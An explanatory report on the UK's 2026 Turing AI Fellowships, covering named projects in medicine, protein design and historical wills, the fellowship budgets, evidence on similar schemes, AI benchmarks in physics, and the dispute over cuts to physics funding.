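Medical records can mislead a model in ways that DNA cannot, because they show what doctors looked for and wrote down. People who rarely see a doctor therefore appear healthier than they are. A model might also learn that a statin prescription predicts heart disease, which is true but useless for prevention because the doctor had already noticed the risk. Inouye could avoid some of these mistakes by giving the model only what a doctor would have known on the day of the prediction.

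The same data could also lead to new therapies. People who inherit a variant that disables the gene PCSK9 have unusually low cholesterol and seldom develop heart disease. This persuaded companies to develop drugs that block the protein the gene makes. If Inouye's models identified other proteins whose natural variation protects people, those proteins could be targets for new drugs. Such a drug would take far longer than a three-year fellowship to reach patients.

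Inouye can show better prediction much sooner than better health. The new model should beat both the standard check-up and a simple polygenic score on patients from a hospital or country that supplied none of the training data. Its predicted risks should also be calibrated, like the probabilities from Monroe's classifier, and Inouye should check this separately for each ancestry group. Only a trial could show that the predictions improve health. Researchers would randomly assign patients to doctors who either see the model's predictions or don't, then count heart attacks in both groups.

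### How a model designs a protein

Jonathan Phillips plans to combine AI with laboratory experiments to help scientists understand and design proteins for medicine, biotechnology and environmental sensing. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid, so a fairly short chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹³⁰) possible sequences. Nobody can search them all, and very few would fold into anything useful.

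For decades, biologists mostly engineered proteins by randomly changing a natural protein and keeping the versions that worked best. This is effective, but only if a natural protein already does something close to the desired job. AI models can now generate designs for entirely new proteins, usually in several steps.

To design a protein that sticks to part of a virus, a biologist can use a diffusion model, similar to those that generate pictures. The model starts with amino acids in random positions beside the virus protein and moves them a little at a time until they form a plausible backbone, the path the protein chain follows through space. A second network chooses amino acids that should fold into that backbone. A third program, such as AlphaFold, then predicts the shape from the sequence alone, and the biologist discards designs whose predicted shape differs from the intended one.

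Researchers have designed proteins that bind small molecules, speed up reactions and assemble themselves into hollow particles. However, Ellison Institute of Technology's *PhD Projects in Generative Biology* notes that model-generated sequences are often less diverse than natural ones and that researchers have limited control over the outcome.

To test a design, biologists order a piece of DNA that encodes it and put the DNA into bacteria, which make the protein. Some designs fail at this stage because the protein clumps together or the bacteria make too little of it. The biologists purify the rest and measure how strongly each one binds its target. They express this as the dissociation constant, K, the concentration of the designed protein at which half of the target molecules are bound. At a concentration c, when the protein greatly outnumbers its target, the fraction bound is

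c / (c + K).

At a low concentration of 10 nanomolar, a protein with a K of 10 nanomolar would occupy half of its targets, while one with a K of 1,000 nanomolar would occupy only about 1%. Biologists might count both as binders, but the second would probably be useless as a drug at that concentration.

### Designs from a general-purpose model

OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* in November 2026, eight days after UKRI named the fellows. The paper showed that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a news report in Nature. Specialised models also helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

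An 11% success rate is useful because, if every design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90% chance of finding at least one that bound. In practice the chances vary widely between targets, and designs for a difficult one may all fail. RFdiffusion, a specialised model published in 2023, achieved about 19%, also on five targets, but the two rates cannot be compared directly because they depend heavily on the targets and the definition of binding.

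The result weakens one possible reason for Phillips's fellowship. If a biologist can ask a general-purpose model for a protein that binds a given target, they have less need to learn specialised design software. But someone still had to make and test OpenAI's proteins, and nearly nine in ten did not work. Biologists also have to check that a successful protein binds only to its target, remains stable at body temperature and does not trigger an immune response.

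Binding is also one of the simpler protein functions. An enzyme has to bind a molecule, change it and release it. A sensor has to change shape when it binds the right chemical, so that something else can detect the change. A model that designs a single rigid shape may therefore produce a poor sensor even if the protein binds well.

### Measuring how proteins move

Phillips has specialised in this movement. UKRI had already given him a £1.5 million Future Leaders Fellowship to study it, as the University of Exeter's *Rising research star receives prestigious fellowship to develop “molecular movie camera”* (2020) reported. The models that design proteins were trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank. Its structures come mostly from crystals or frozen samples, so they usually show a constantly moving protein in only one or a few positions.

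Biologists can measure the movement with hydrogen/deuterium exchange. They put a protein into heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in place of ordinary hydrogen. Hydrogen atoms along the protein's backbone gradually swap with deuterium from the water, and each swap adds about one atomic mass unit to the protein. Hydrogens on a loose, exposed part swap quickly, while those inside a tightly folded part swap only when it briefly opens. After a set time, the biologists stop the reaction, cut the protein into pieces and weigh the pieces in a mass spectrometer.

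If an exposed hydrogen would swap ten times a second but the measured rate is once every 100 seconds, a thousand times slower, then under the usual assumptions that part of the protein is open about a thousandth of the time. If the rate changes when another molecule attaches to the protein, the biologists know that this part responds, even if it is far from where the molecule attached.

The loosest parts of a protein are the hardest to measure because their hydrogens can swap within a second, while mixing samples by hand usually takes several seconds. Phillips has worked on millisecond measurements and on software for comparing a protein's different states, according to the publications listed in the Living Systems Institute's *Dr Jonathan Phillips*. Faster measurements matter most for disordered proteins, which have no fixed shape. The institute's *Phillips Group* advertised a doctoral project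 on these proteins and their role in the first step of neurodegenerative diseases.

Such data are scarce partly because every protein needs its own experiment, often repeated at many time points and with and without a partner molecule. The results also depend on temperature and acidity, so measurements from different laboratories are hard to combine. A protein's structure can be recorded as a list of atomic positions that anyone can reuse, but its movements, which can take anything from trillionths of a second to minutes, have no equally simple record. Simulations can fill some of the gaps, but they take a lot of computing time for slow movements and must be checked against measurements.

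### What Phillips could build

Phillips may use AI to predict these movements from a protein's sequence, then design proteins that move in a chosen way. In April 2026 he and colleagues published a paper in Nature Biotechnology on artificial protein switches. They had used machine learning to design the switches' receptors, the parts that recognise a particular molecule. When the molecule binds to the receptor, it changes the protein's activity at another place. Environmental sensors could work this way, for example by producing a coloured product when a pollutant binds.

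In another of Phillips's projects, experiments and protein design could support each other. Some animals appear to sense the Earth's magnetic field with proteins called cryptochromes, in which the field affects pairs of molecules with unpaired electrons. The University of Exeter's *Protein Quantum Logic Gates* describes laboratory tests that measure this effect both at the pair and elsewhere in the protein. Researchers can alter a protein with generative AI tools, measure whether it is more or less sensitive to magnetism, and use the result to choose the next alteration. If a design fails, they can use the two measurements to tell whether the pair did not respond or the signal did not reach the rest of the protein.

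The most convincing test would compare two design models, one trained with the movement data and one without. Phillips could generate 100 switches with each and have colleagues test all 200 without knowing which model produced them. If 20 from the first model worked and 10 from the second, the difference would be only about twice its standard error, which is encouraging but not conclusive. He would probably need several hundred designs, so cheaper and faster tests may matter as much to the project as better AI.

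### A million wills

Judging by its size, Neil Cummins's collection may come from the registers of the Prerogative Court of Canterbury, a church court that dealt mainly with wealthier people in the south of England. The registers contain about a million wills from 1384 to 1858, though Cummins may use other collections as well. A trained reader who spent an hour on each will would need about 600 years of full-time work to transcribe a million.

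Wills are valuable because few other personal records survive from before 1800. The University of Exeter's *The Material Culture of Wills, England 1540-1790*, the website of a separate project, points out that people did not have to describe their belongings in a will, but most chose to leave some named items to a particular relative or friend. These choices show what people valued and whom they trusted. Economic historians can also use wills to learn who was related to whom and how families passed on their wealth.

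Cummins has studied inheritance mainly through later records. From 1858 a government office recorded wills and published an index with the value of each estate. In 2015 Cummins and the economist Gregory Clark used these values to follow nearly 19,000 people with rare surnames over five generations. People who share a very rare surname are probably related, so the two could follow families without identifying every parent and child.

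They concluded that the underlying persistence of wealth was between 0.70 and 0.75, much higher than most estimates from directly comparing parents with children. At 0.7, the children of a family with ten times the average wealth can expect 10^0.7 ≈ 5 times the average, the grandchildren about 3 times and the great-grandchildren about 2.2 times. At 0.4, the great-grandchildren can expect only about 1.2 times the average.

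Other economists have objected that surname averages may exaggerate how much individuals inherit, because people with the same surname can share a region, religion or social position as well as ancestors. Cummins could test this with wills that name parents and children.

In 2021 Cummins published an analysis of some 60 million English death and probate records from 1892 to 1992. At the start of the period, the richest 1% owned 73% of the wealth that people left at death. By the end they owned 20%, but the typical person died with almost nothing throughout. Cummins later estimated that elite families had hidden 20% to 32% of their wealth from official records. The same could be true of earlier centuries, so even a perfectly transcribed will might be a poor guide to what the person owned.

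### Reading old handwriting

To read a page, a program usually finds the lines of writing and passes an image of each one to a neural network trained on pages that people have transcribed. Faulkner (2023) explained in *How AI can decode ancient scripts* that the network learns how marks correspond to letters, for example that a half circle is a "c". It also learns which letters tend to follow one another, which helps with blots and abbreviations.

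The Exeter project planned to train such a model with help from the public. *Digitising 25,000 wills* (Smith, 2024) described how AI could make that collection easier to use. Cummins's collection is at least 40 times as large, so correcting every page by hand would be impractical.

General-purpose AI models have since become much better at reading handwriting. In *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition*, Cohen (2025) called handwriting recognition one of the hardest problems in digital humanities and declared it solved, illustrating the article with a letter that the mathematician George Boole wrote in 1850. A sixteenth-century clerk's handwriting is much harder to read than a Victorian's. But the Canterbury registers were copied by professional clerks, who wrote more uniformly than most people, so a model could learn one clerk's handwriting and then read thousands of pages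 of it.

Researchers usually score a transcription by its character error rate:

(wrong letters + missing letters + extra letters) / letters in the correct text

Suppose a will contains the words "to my sonne John", which have 16 characters including spaces, and the program transcribes them as "to my sone Iohn". It has missed one letter and got another wrong, so the error rate is 2/16, or 12.5%, although a historian would still understand the phrase.

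Other mistakes are much worse. Clerks often wrote sums in Roman numerals, and a program that read "xl" as "xx" would turn £40 into £20. In a will of 3,000 characters, that mistake adds only 0.03 percentage points to the error rate. Cummins therefore needs separate error rates for names, sums of money and family relationships.

Even a low overall error rate damages many names. If 5% of characters were wrong at random, a 12-letter full name would be completely correct only 54% of the time, compared with 89% if 1% were wrong. When a general-purpose language model fails to read a name, it may also supply a common one that fits the sentence, which is harder to notice than the nonsense older programs often produced.

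### Finding the same person twice

After transcribing the wills, Cummins will have to work out whether a John Smith named in his father's 1640 will is the same John Smith who made a will in 1675. Historians call this record linkage. A standard method compares how often each detail matches in two records of the same person with how often it would match by chance.

Suppose any of 100,000 men could have been the son, so the odds for a particular one start at about 1 in 100,000. If the first name John appears in 95% of true matches, after allowing for errors, and belongs to 20% of all men, agreement on it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20, or about 4.8. If Smith appears in 90% of true matches and belongs to 1.3% of men, agreement on it multiplies them by about 69. Suppose that the parish also agrees, and that this multiplies the odds by 1,600. The final odds are then

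0.00001 × 4.8 × 69 × 1,600 ≈ 5.3,

or a probability of about 84%. With a surname that only one man in 50,000 had, the probability would be over 99.9%. (The method assumes that the details are independent, which is not quite true, since families with the same surname often lived in the same parish.)

AI could help by using more of the information in each will. If two documents mention a sister called Thomasine and a field with an unusual name, they probably concern the same family, even if the program has misread the surname. Earlier linkage programs mostly relied on a few details such as name, age and place of birth, and wills seldom give a person's age.

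### How mistakes change the history

Mistakes in linking records tend to make society look more mobile than it was. Suppose the wealth of fathers and sons has a correlation of 0.6, but one link in five connects a father to an unrelated man. The wrong pairs have no correlation on average, so the measured correlation falls to about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which makes family background seem less important than it was.

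Misread sums can make society look more unequal than it was. If 100 people each left £100 and the program read one sum as £1,000, the richest 1% would appear to own 9% of the wealth instead of 1%. Random mistakes do not cancel out, because an extra zero adds far more to a sum than a missing zero takes away.

People with common names, or who moved to another county, are harder to link across records, so the linked families may be unusually settled or have unusual surnames. Even a perfectly transcribed will can give a false picture of a family. A father might leave out a daughter who had received her share when she married, or an eldest son who was due to inherit the land anyway. Most people left no will, and for most of the period a married woman generally needed her husband's consent to make one.

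Valuing an estate is also hard because many wills leave specific sums to some people and "the residue" to someone else, without stating its value. Cummins could estimate the missing amounts from tax records, which exist for many estates from 1796 onwards, but for earlier centuries he may have to rely on occupations, land and the size of the gifts.

To measure the errors, Cummins could ask specialists to transcribe a random sample of wills from every period without seeing the program's version. He could check the family links against well-documented genealogies, but these mostly cover the rich, so he would also need ordinary families that historians have reconstructed by hand. If the checks showed that a fifth of the links were wrong, he could correct the correlation in the example by dividing 0.48 by 0.8. Other historians could do the same if he published the error rates with the transcriptions,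 and they could correct individual wills if each transcription came with an image of the page.

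## What £39 million buys and whether such fellowships work

The £39 million averages £1.95 million for each of the 20 fellows. Few will receive close to that, because a Pioneer Fellow can get at most £1.75 million and a Global Fellow probably gets more than £3 million. The table compares the fellowships with two other awards that UKRI made in 2026.

| Award | Public money | Recipients | Average |
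|---|---|---|---|
| Turing AI Fellowships, November | £39 million | 20 fellows | £1.95 million |
| Ernest Rutherford Fellowships, August | £6 million | 7 fellows | £0.86 million |
| AI research labs, June | Up to £60 million | 2 labs | Up to £30 million |

The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), the part of UKRI that funds particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics, awards Ernest Rutherford Fellowships to early-career physicists, usually for five years. A Pioneer Fellow on £1.5 million or more over three years receives about three times as much a year as a Rutherford Fellow. Much of the difference is due to seniority, since a Pioneer has a higher salary and a team to pay. But the research can be similar. STFC gave one of the seven awards to Benedikt Maier of Imperial College London, who will use AI to help select data at the Large Hadron Collider as it arrives, so that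 physicists can look for kinds of dark matter they currently miss.

The two labs are a larger investment in core AI research than the Global Fellowships, which can cost at most £13.5 million for three fellows. One lab, led by University College London, will develop open-source AI for widely available hardware, and the other, led by Oxford, will look for ways to train AI without vast central data centres. UKRI gave each lab about £8 million at first and planned to release the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026.

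The fellowships' £39 million is 2.4% of the £1.6 billion that UKRI has committed directly to AI over four years. While both schemes are running, they will probably cost £11 million to £12 million a year, or about 3% of UKRI's average yearly commitment. The government promised over £700 million more for AI in its autumn Budget, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Of that, £120 million goes to the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. This is about three times the cost of the fellowships.

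UKRI has also lost larger sums, such as the £46 million it spent upgrading an airborne laboratory before cancelling the laboratory's funding. ITPro's *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms* reported this from an inquiry by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending. The committee's *UK could be left on sidelines of global tech race* also criticised the regional divide in UKRI's funding, half of which goes to London, the South East and the East of England. Four of the six named fellows work in those regions and none works in the north of England, though some of the other 14 may.

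### What a Pioneer award can pay for

The table gives a possible budget for a Pioneer Fellow, based on rough estimates of what British universities pay. Salaries include pension and tax contributions.

| Item | Full cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Half of the fellow's time, at £110,000 a year | £165,000 |
| Three postdoctoral researchers, at £55,000 a year each | £495,000 |
| One software engineer, at £60,000 a year | £180,000 |
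| Overheads, at £70,000 a year for each full-time post | £945,000 |
| Equipment | £200,000 |
| Travel, training and data | £200,000 |
| Total | £2,185,000 |

UKRI would pay 80% of this, or £1,748,000, which is almost exactly the maximum. The fellow gets a team of four, and overheads take up 43% of the budget.

Most of the computing comes on top of this, because UKRI wants fellows to rely mainly on the government's supercomputers. Applicants estimated their needs in February 2026, but UKRI did not judge them on these estimates. Before starting, each successful fellow had to complete compliance forms, estimate their use for all three years and apply for 10,000 GPU hours through the "Gateway route". Those hours, enough to run eight GPUs for 52 days, let fellows learn how the machines work and fix technical problems before the research begins.

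If a commercial provider charged £2 per GPU hour, a Pioneer's equal share of about 353,000 hours would be worth roughly £700,000, two-fifths as much as the largest grant. The 11 million hours that UKRI reserved for both groups would be worth £22 million. If the £39 million covers only grants, the fellowships could therefore cost the public considerably more than UKRI announced. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI unit can each receive even more computing time, up to a million hours, according to DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*.

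Fellows must arrange their own access to data. Inouye, who needs health records, and Buckley, who may need surveys owned by wind farm developers, could find this harder than getting computing time.

### Competing with companies for AI researchers

A Global Fellow's salary is unlikely to match what a leading AI company pays. The Alan Turing Institute recently advertised for a distinguished scientist at a salary of at most £115,000 a year. If a company pays a senior researcher £500,000 a year, matching that salary for five years would cost £2.5 million, more than half of the largest Global award, before the university had hired anyone else. The scheme will therefore appeal mainly to people who already accept academic pay, or who care more about choosing their own problems and publishing the results. A fellow can also keep a part-time job in industry.

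Access to computing power is another reason for researchers to stay at a company. If the time reserved for Global Fellows were divided equally, each would get about 1.7 million GPU hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU hours, on somewhat weaker chips, for the main training of its V3 model in 2024. A fellow could do serious experiments with that share but could not compete with the companies that train the largest models.

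Visa costs are a smaller problem. At 2025 rates, a Global Talent visa cost £766 per person. Migrants also paid a yearly health surcharge of £1,035 for each adult and £776 for each child. For a couple with two children who came for five years, the total was

4 × £766 + 5 × (2 × £1,035 + 2 × £776) = £21,174.

This is a lot for a family to pay in advance, but EPSRC's separate grant of up to about £40,000 would cover it and leave nearly £19,000 for the move. Companies that Sovereign AI invests in get better terms, with ten free visas each initially and decisions within a working day.

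Events in the United States should have helped UKRI. The American government cut many research grants in 2025, and that September it introduced a $100,000 fee for new applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign researchers use. Nature polled its readers in March 2025, and three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 scientists who replied said they were considering leaving the country. But unhappy scientists were more likely to reply, and many people who consider leaving never do.

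AI researchers also had less reason to leave than most scientists. The cuts mainly affected scientists who relied on federal grants, while American AI companies were hiring at very high salaries. Those who did want to move to Britain had other options, including the Global Talent Fund, a £54 million scheme that the UK government announced in June 2025 to recruit 60 to 80 researchers in several fields. That is £675,000 to £900,000 per researcher, so the maximum award for one Global Fellow could pay for five or more people through the fund.

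UKRI filled only three of the five places it offered, which may be because it struggled to recruit. Even if all three fellows stay permanently, it will be hard to tell whether they would have moved to Britain without the award.

### What evaluations of similar schemes found

Economists have evaluated larger schemes abroad, and two of their studies are especially relevant. In 2023 Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published a study of China's Young Thousand Talents programme in *Science*. The programme offers young scientists working abroad money to return. Those who accepted were good researchers, but those who declined tended to have stronger records. After moving, the recruits published about 28% more papers than similar scientists who had stayed abroad. The gain was mainly in papers on which they were the last author, usually the head of the team, and the economists attributed it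 to larger grants and teams.

If this also applies in Britain, UKRI is more likely to attract strong researchers who lack funding or staff where they are than the most successful people in the field. That could still be a good result, because a researcher with good ideas and a small group may gain more from £4.5 million than a famous one who already has plenty of funding.

The other study, by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011), is more relevant to the Pioneers. They compared 73 scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that supports biologists for five years at a time and lets them change research direction, with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards. They estimated that the institute's support increased a scientist's output by 39% and nearly doubled the number of papers among the most cited 1%. They adjusted for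 the scientists' earlier records, but the institute may still have been good at choosing people who were about to do well.

The institute tolerated early failure and usually renewed its support after the first term. A Pioneer Fellow has three years, spends part of that time learning AI and hiring staff, and has to report every six months. The gains may therefore be smaller.

The evidence on the earlier Turing AI Fellows is weaker than that in either study, because neither the government's list nor UKRI's account of their achievements includes a comparison with similar researchers who did not win. The Pioneers must take part in a final evaluation, and UKRI could make that comparison for them by also tracking applicants who were interviewed but narrowly missed out.

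### Does AI help a whole discipline?

UKRI wants the Pioneers to persuade others in their disciplines to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) found that using AI might be better for individual scientists than for their fields.

The researchers took 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, the papers that used AI. It found 310,957, or 0.75%. The researchers then compared these papers and their authors with the rest.

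| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per scientist each year | 3.02 times as many | |
| Citations per scientist each year | 4.84 times as many | |
| Years before a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 | 8.70 |
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| Range of topics | 4.63% narrower | |
| Later papers' engagement with each other | 22% less | |

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to place each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They sampled batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how widely each batch was spread. To measure engagement, they counted how often papers that cited the same earlier work also cited each other. They did so less often when the earlier work was an AI paper, which makes it more likely that some researchers duplicated each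 other's work.

They also looked at why AI spread faster in some areas than others. Scientists used AI where there was plenty of data, and a topic's existing popularity or priority among funders made almost no difference. Questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, risked being neglected.

### Doubts about the figures

Hao and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully prove cause and effect. They also missed any AI use that authors did not mention, and left out the social sciences and humanities, so the results may not apply to a historian like Cummins.

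The comparison of individuals has a further problem, because Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI scientist. If AI had no effect on anyone's output and each paper had a 0.75% chance of using it, someone who wrote five papers would have a 4% chance of being counted as an AI scientist, and someone who wrote 50 would have a 31% chance. AI scientists would then appear much more productive because productive people have more chances to use AI at least once. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, which answers part of this objection, but the true effect is probably well below a factor of three.

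AI papers cover a 4.63% narrower range than other papers, but science as a whole has not narrowed by that much, since over 99% of the papers do not use AI. AI papers may also lie close together partly because their abstracts all contain phrases such as "neural network". Papers that share another technique, such as electron microscopy, might cluster too. Comparing AI with several other techniques would show how much of the narrowing is specific to AI.

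*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reached a more favourable result. Research that used AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and had more citations in both the short and the long term. Novelty and citations were high in work that adapted AI creatively to a field rather than simply importing it as a tool. These measures are indirect. The two studies are compatible, because a paper can be novel and still be one of many on a popular subject.

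Both studies offer some support for the Pioneer scheme's design. Someone who knows a field well is well placed to adapt AI to it, and the 2026 study suggests that experienced researchers could use AI especially well because they can judge which paths to follow. Some named projects could also create data where little exists, such as Cummins's transcribed wills and Phillips's measurements of how proteins move. If Inouye's work relies on UK Biobank, which thousands of researchers already use, it is closer to what worries Hao and colleagues.

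AI has been spreading through science without these fellowships. Between 1980 and 2025, the share of papers involving AI rose about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology. Seventeen people can add little to this growth by using AI themselves, so the scheme's value depends on whether they produce methods or data that others in their fields would otherwise lack.

### General-purpose models and a three-year award

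Some of the skills the Pioneers are supposed to learn may soon matter less. OpenAI published the safety report for its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, four weeks before the Pioneer projects began. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) then tested the model on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer.

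Physicists had made many of the problems by altering a calculation from one of their recent papers. One of these papers concerned black holes in five dimensions, and the new problem was to find the answer in four. An AI agent had to find the paper without being told which it was, adapt the equations, and write a program to solve them that could handle the points where they break down. One of the physicists who wrote the original paper needed about a day to solve the problem.

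The agents could search the web and run their own programs, but got no hints. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of $2.33. In the budget above, a day of a postdoctoral researcher's time costs about £570, including overheads. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of the model's other answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Without the web, the model still solved 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the research literature.

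The case against the training part of the fellowships is therefore fairly strong. A biologist who spends a year learning to program neural networks in 2027 may be learning to do what an agent can already do for a few dollars. OpenAI's protein designs raise the same doubt about specialised design software. The models will probably be much better by the time the awards end in 2029.

Chandra and colleagues still think physics needs human experts. A calculation with a definite answer appears only late in a project, after someone has chosen a theory, asked a worthwhile question about it and found a way to make the question precise. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a related problem when the original is too hard, and tend to propose new problems full of uninteresting details. They added that they could not quantify these impressions and were not making predictions about future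 AI.

In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found lower scores when they also marked the reasoning. Five models fully solved 49% to 68% of the problems that asked them to derive published results. On problems that changed the theoretical conditions, they solved 19% to 74% without outside material. Four of the models did better with tools, but still made conceptual errors and left out arguments. However, when Chandra and colleagues gave five agents the same set of problems, scores ranged from 42% to 98%, so the lower scores in *PHYRD* may partly reflect weaker models.

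A better reason to keep the fellowships is that most of the named projects need things an agent cannot get by calculating. Bezerra needs a detector beside a reactor, Buckley needs measurements of the seabed, and someone has to test Phillips's proteins. Most of a fellow's budget pays for staff, equipment and overheads. If programming takes less time, the team can do more experiments.

Knowing the subject also helps in checking an agent's work. On the black hole problem, two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which an expert would notice. UKRI asks Pioneers to learn to lead a team that applies AI well. That ability should stay useful longer than any particular programming skill, provided the Pioneers revise their training plans as the models improve.

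The effect on beginners may be more serious. Until recently, some of the 50 problems would have made good first projects for new researchers, but Chandra and colleagues now consider them suitable only for practice. Hao and colleagues had already found that teams using AI had fewer junior scientists, in data mostly from before such agents existed. A Pioneer who hires three postdoctoral researchers will need to find them work that still teaches them to do research.

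### The dispute over physics funding

UKRI's spending on AI is growing while funding for physics and astronomy is being cut. According to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025), UKRI announced in December 2025 that AI research would receive almost £400 million a year by 2030, while funding for curiosity-driven research, which scientists propose themselves without a practical goal, would stay broadly flat. Six weeks later Michele Dougherty, the head of STFC, told physicists and astronomers that the council would cut their funding by 30%. In *UK government proposes 30% budget cut to astronomy and physics research*, Robert Massey of the Royal Astronomical Society called this the worst outcome for the field in decades.

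UKRI's main answer is that AI did not take the money. It now divides most of its budget into separate "buckets", including one for curiosity-driven research and one for government priorities such as AI, according to its *2026 budget allocations*. The curiosity-driven bucket is the largest, with £14.5 billion of the £38.6 billion planned for 2026 to 2030, according to the University of Cambridge's *UKRI Unveils Record £38.6 Billion Investment Plan with New ‘Bucket’ Funding Model*. In April 2026 Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, and Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, told a committee of MPs in a letter that they had not weighed the £1.6 billion for AI against the money for particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). They also admitted in the letter that missing a deadline for international postdoctoral grants had been a serious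 mistake.

UKRI blames the cuts on STFC's costs. In an open letter in February, Chapman wrote that energy prices and exchange rates had added more than £50 million a year, and that some projects had cost more than expected. Times Higher Education's *More ‘tough decisions’ on science spending to come* reported that STFC's core budget would rise only from £835 million to £842 million by 2030. If prices rose by 2% a year over four years, that budget would buy about 7% less by the end. The Public Accounts Committee's findings partly support UKRI's account. The MPs concluded that STFC's plans were unaffordable, but that UKRI should have realised this sooner.

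This explains why STFC had to save money, but not why UKRI left its budget flat while increasing spending on AI. Even if nobody compared AI with particle physics directly, someone had to decide how much went into each bucket. Chapman wrote in the same letter that the government had told UKRI to "focus and do fewer things better", and that some areas would gain while others lost. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research funding, found it hard to work out how curiosity-driven funding was changing, because UKRI was moving items between categories.

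Trust suffered too. According to Beyond the Vote, Vallance told MPs in March that no cuts were taking place, and a group of early-career physicists replied that this was impossible to reconcile with what was happening to them. Times Higher Education's *Onwurah* (2026) reported that in July Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, criticised "substantive" changes to the minutes of an STFC meeting about the savings.

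The final cuts were smaller than STFC had first proposed. In July it announced that the science budget for the three fields would fall by 2.7% over four years. Current projects would continue to the end of their grants, and STFC promised to protect postdoctoral researchers. But the Jodrell Bank observatory warned that it might have to close after losing £2.8 million of support (Times Higher Education, *Jodrell Bank loses funding as STFC details physics cuts*, 2026), and UKRI cancelled several important international projects. The Institute of Physics called the cuts "ruinous" (Banks, *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts*, 2026).

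In a survey of 405 early-career physicists in the three fields, 69% planned to leave the UK for their next job and only one in 20 felt confident of getting another post there, according to Times Higher Education's *UK physics postdocs 'planning for alternative employment'*. The most worried may have been the most likely to reply, as with Nature's poll of American scientists. One of the survey's two organisers, Lucien Heurtier of King's College London, had just won an Ernest Rutherford Fellowship. UKRI replied that it was keeping the number of postdoctoral researchers on these grants at the 2025–26 level, which physicists say was already lower than in earlier years.

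The dispute was still going on when UKRI named the Turing AI Fellows. The next day, Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s ‘move fast and break things’ attitude ‘damaging system’* (2026) reported that physicists and astronomers had warned of a "spiral of decline" in universities.

Cancelling the fellowships would have saved £39 million, only 6.5% of the roughly £600 million in cost overruns that STFC faced over four years. Some of the money will return to physics. If Bezerra and Monroe both hold Pioneer Fellowships, they could receive up to £3.5 million between them, more than Jodrell Bank lost. But they have to spend it on research that uses AI, and other physicists may decide to add AI to their next proposals whether or not their research needs it.
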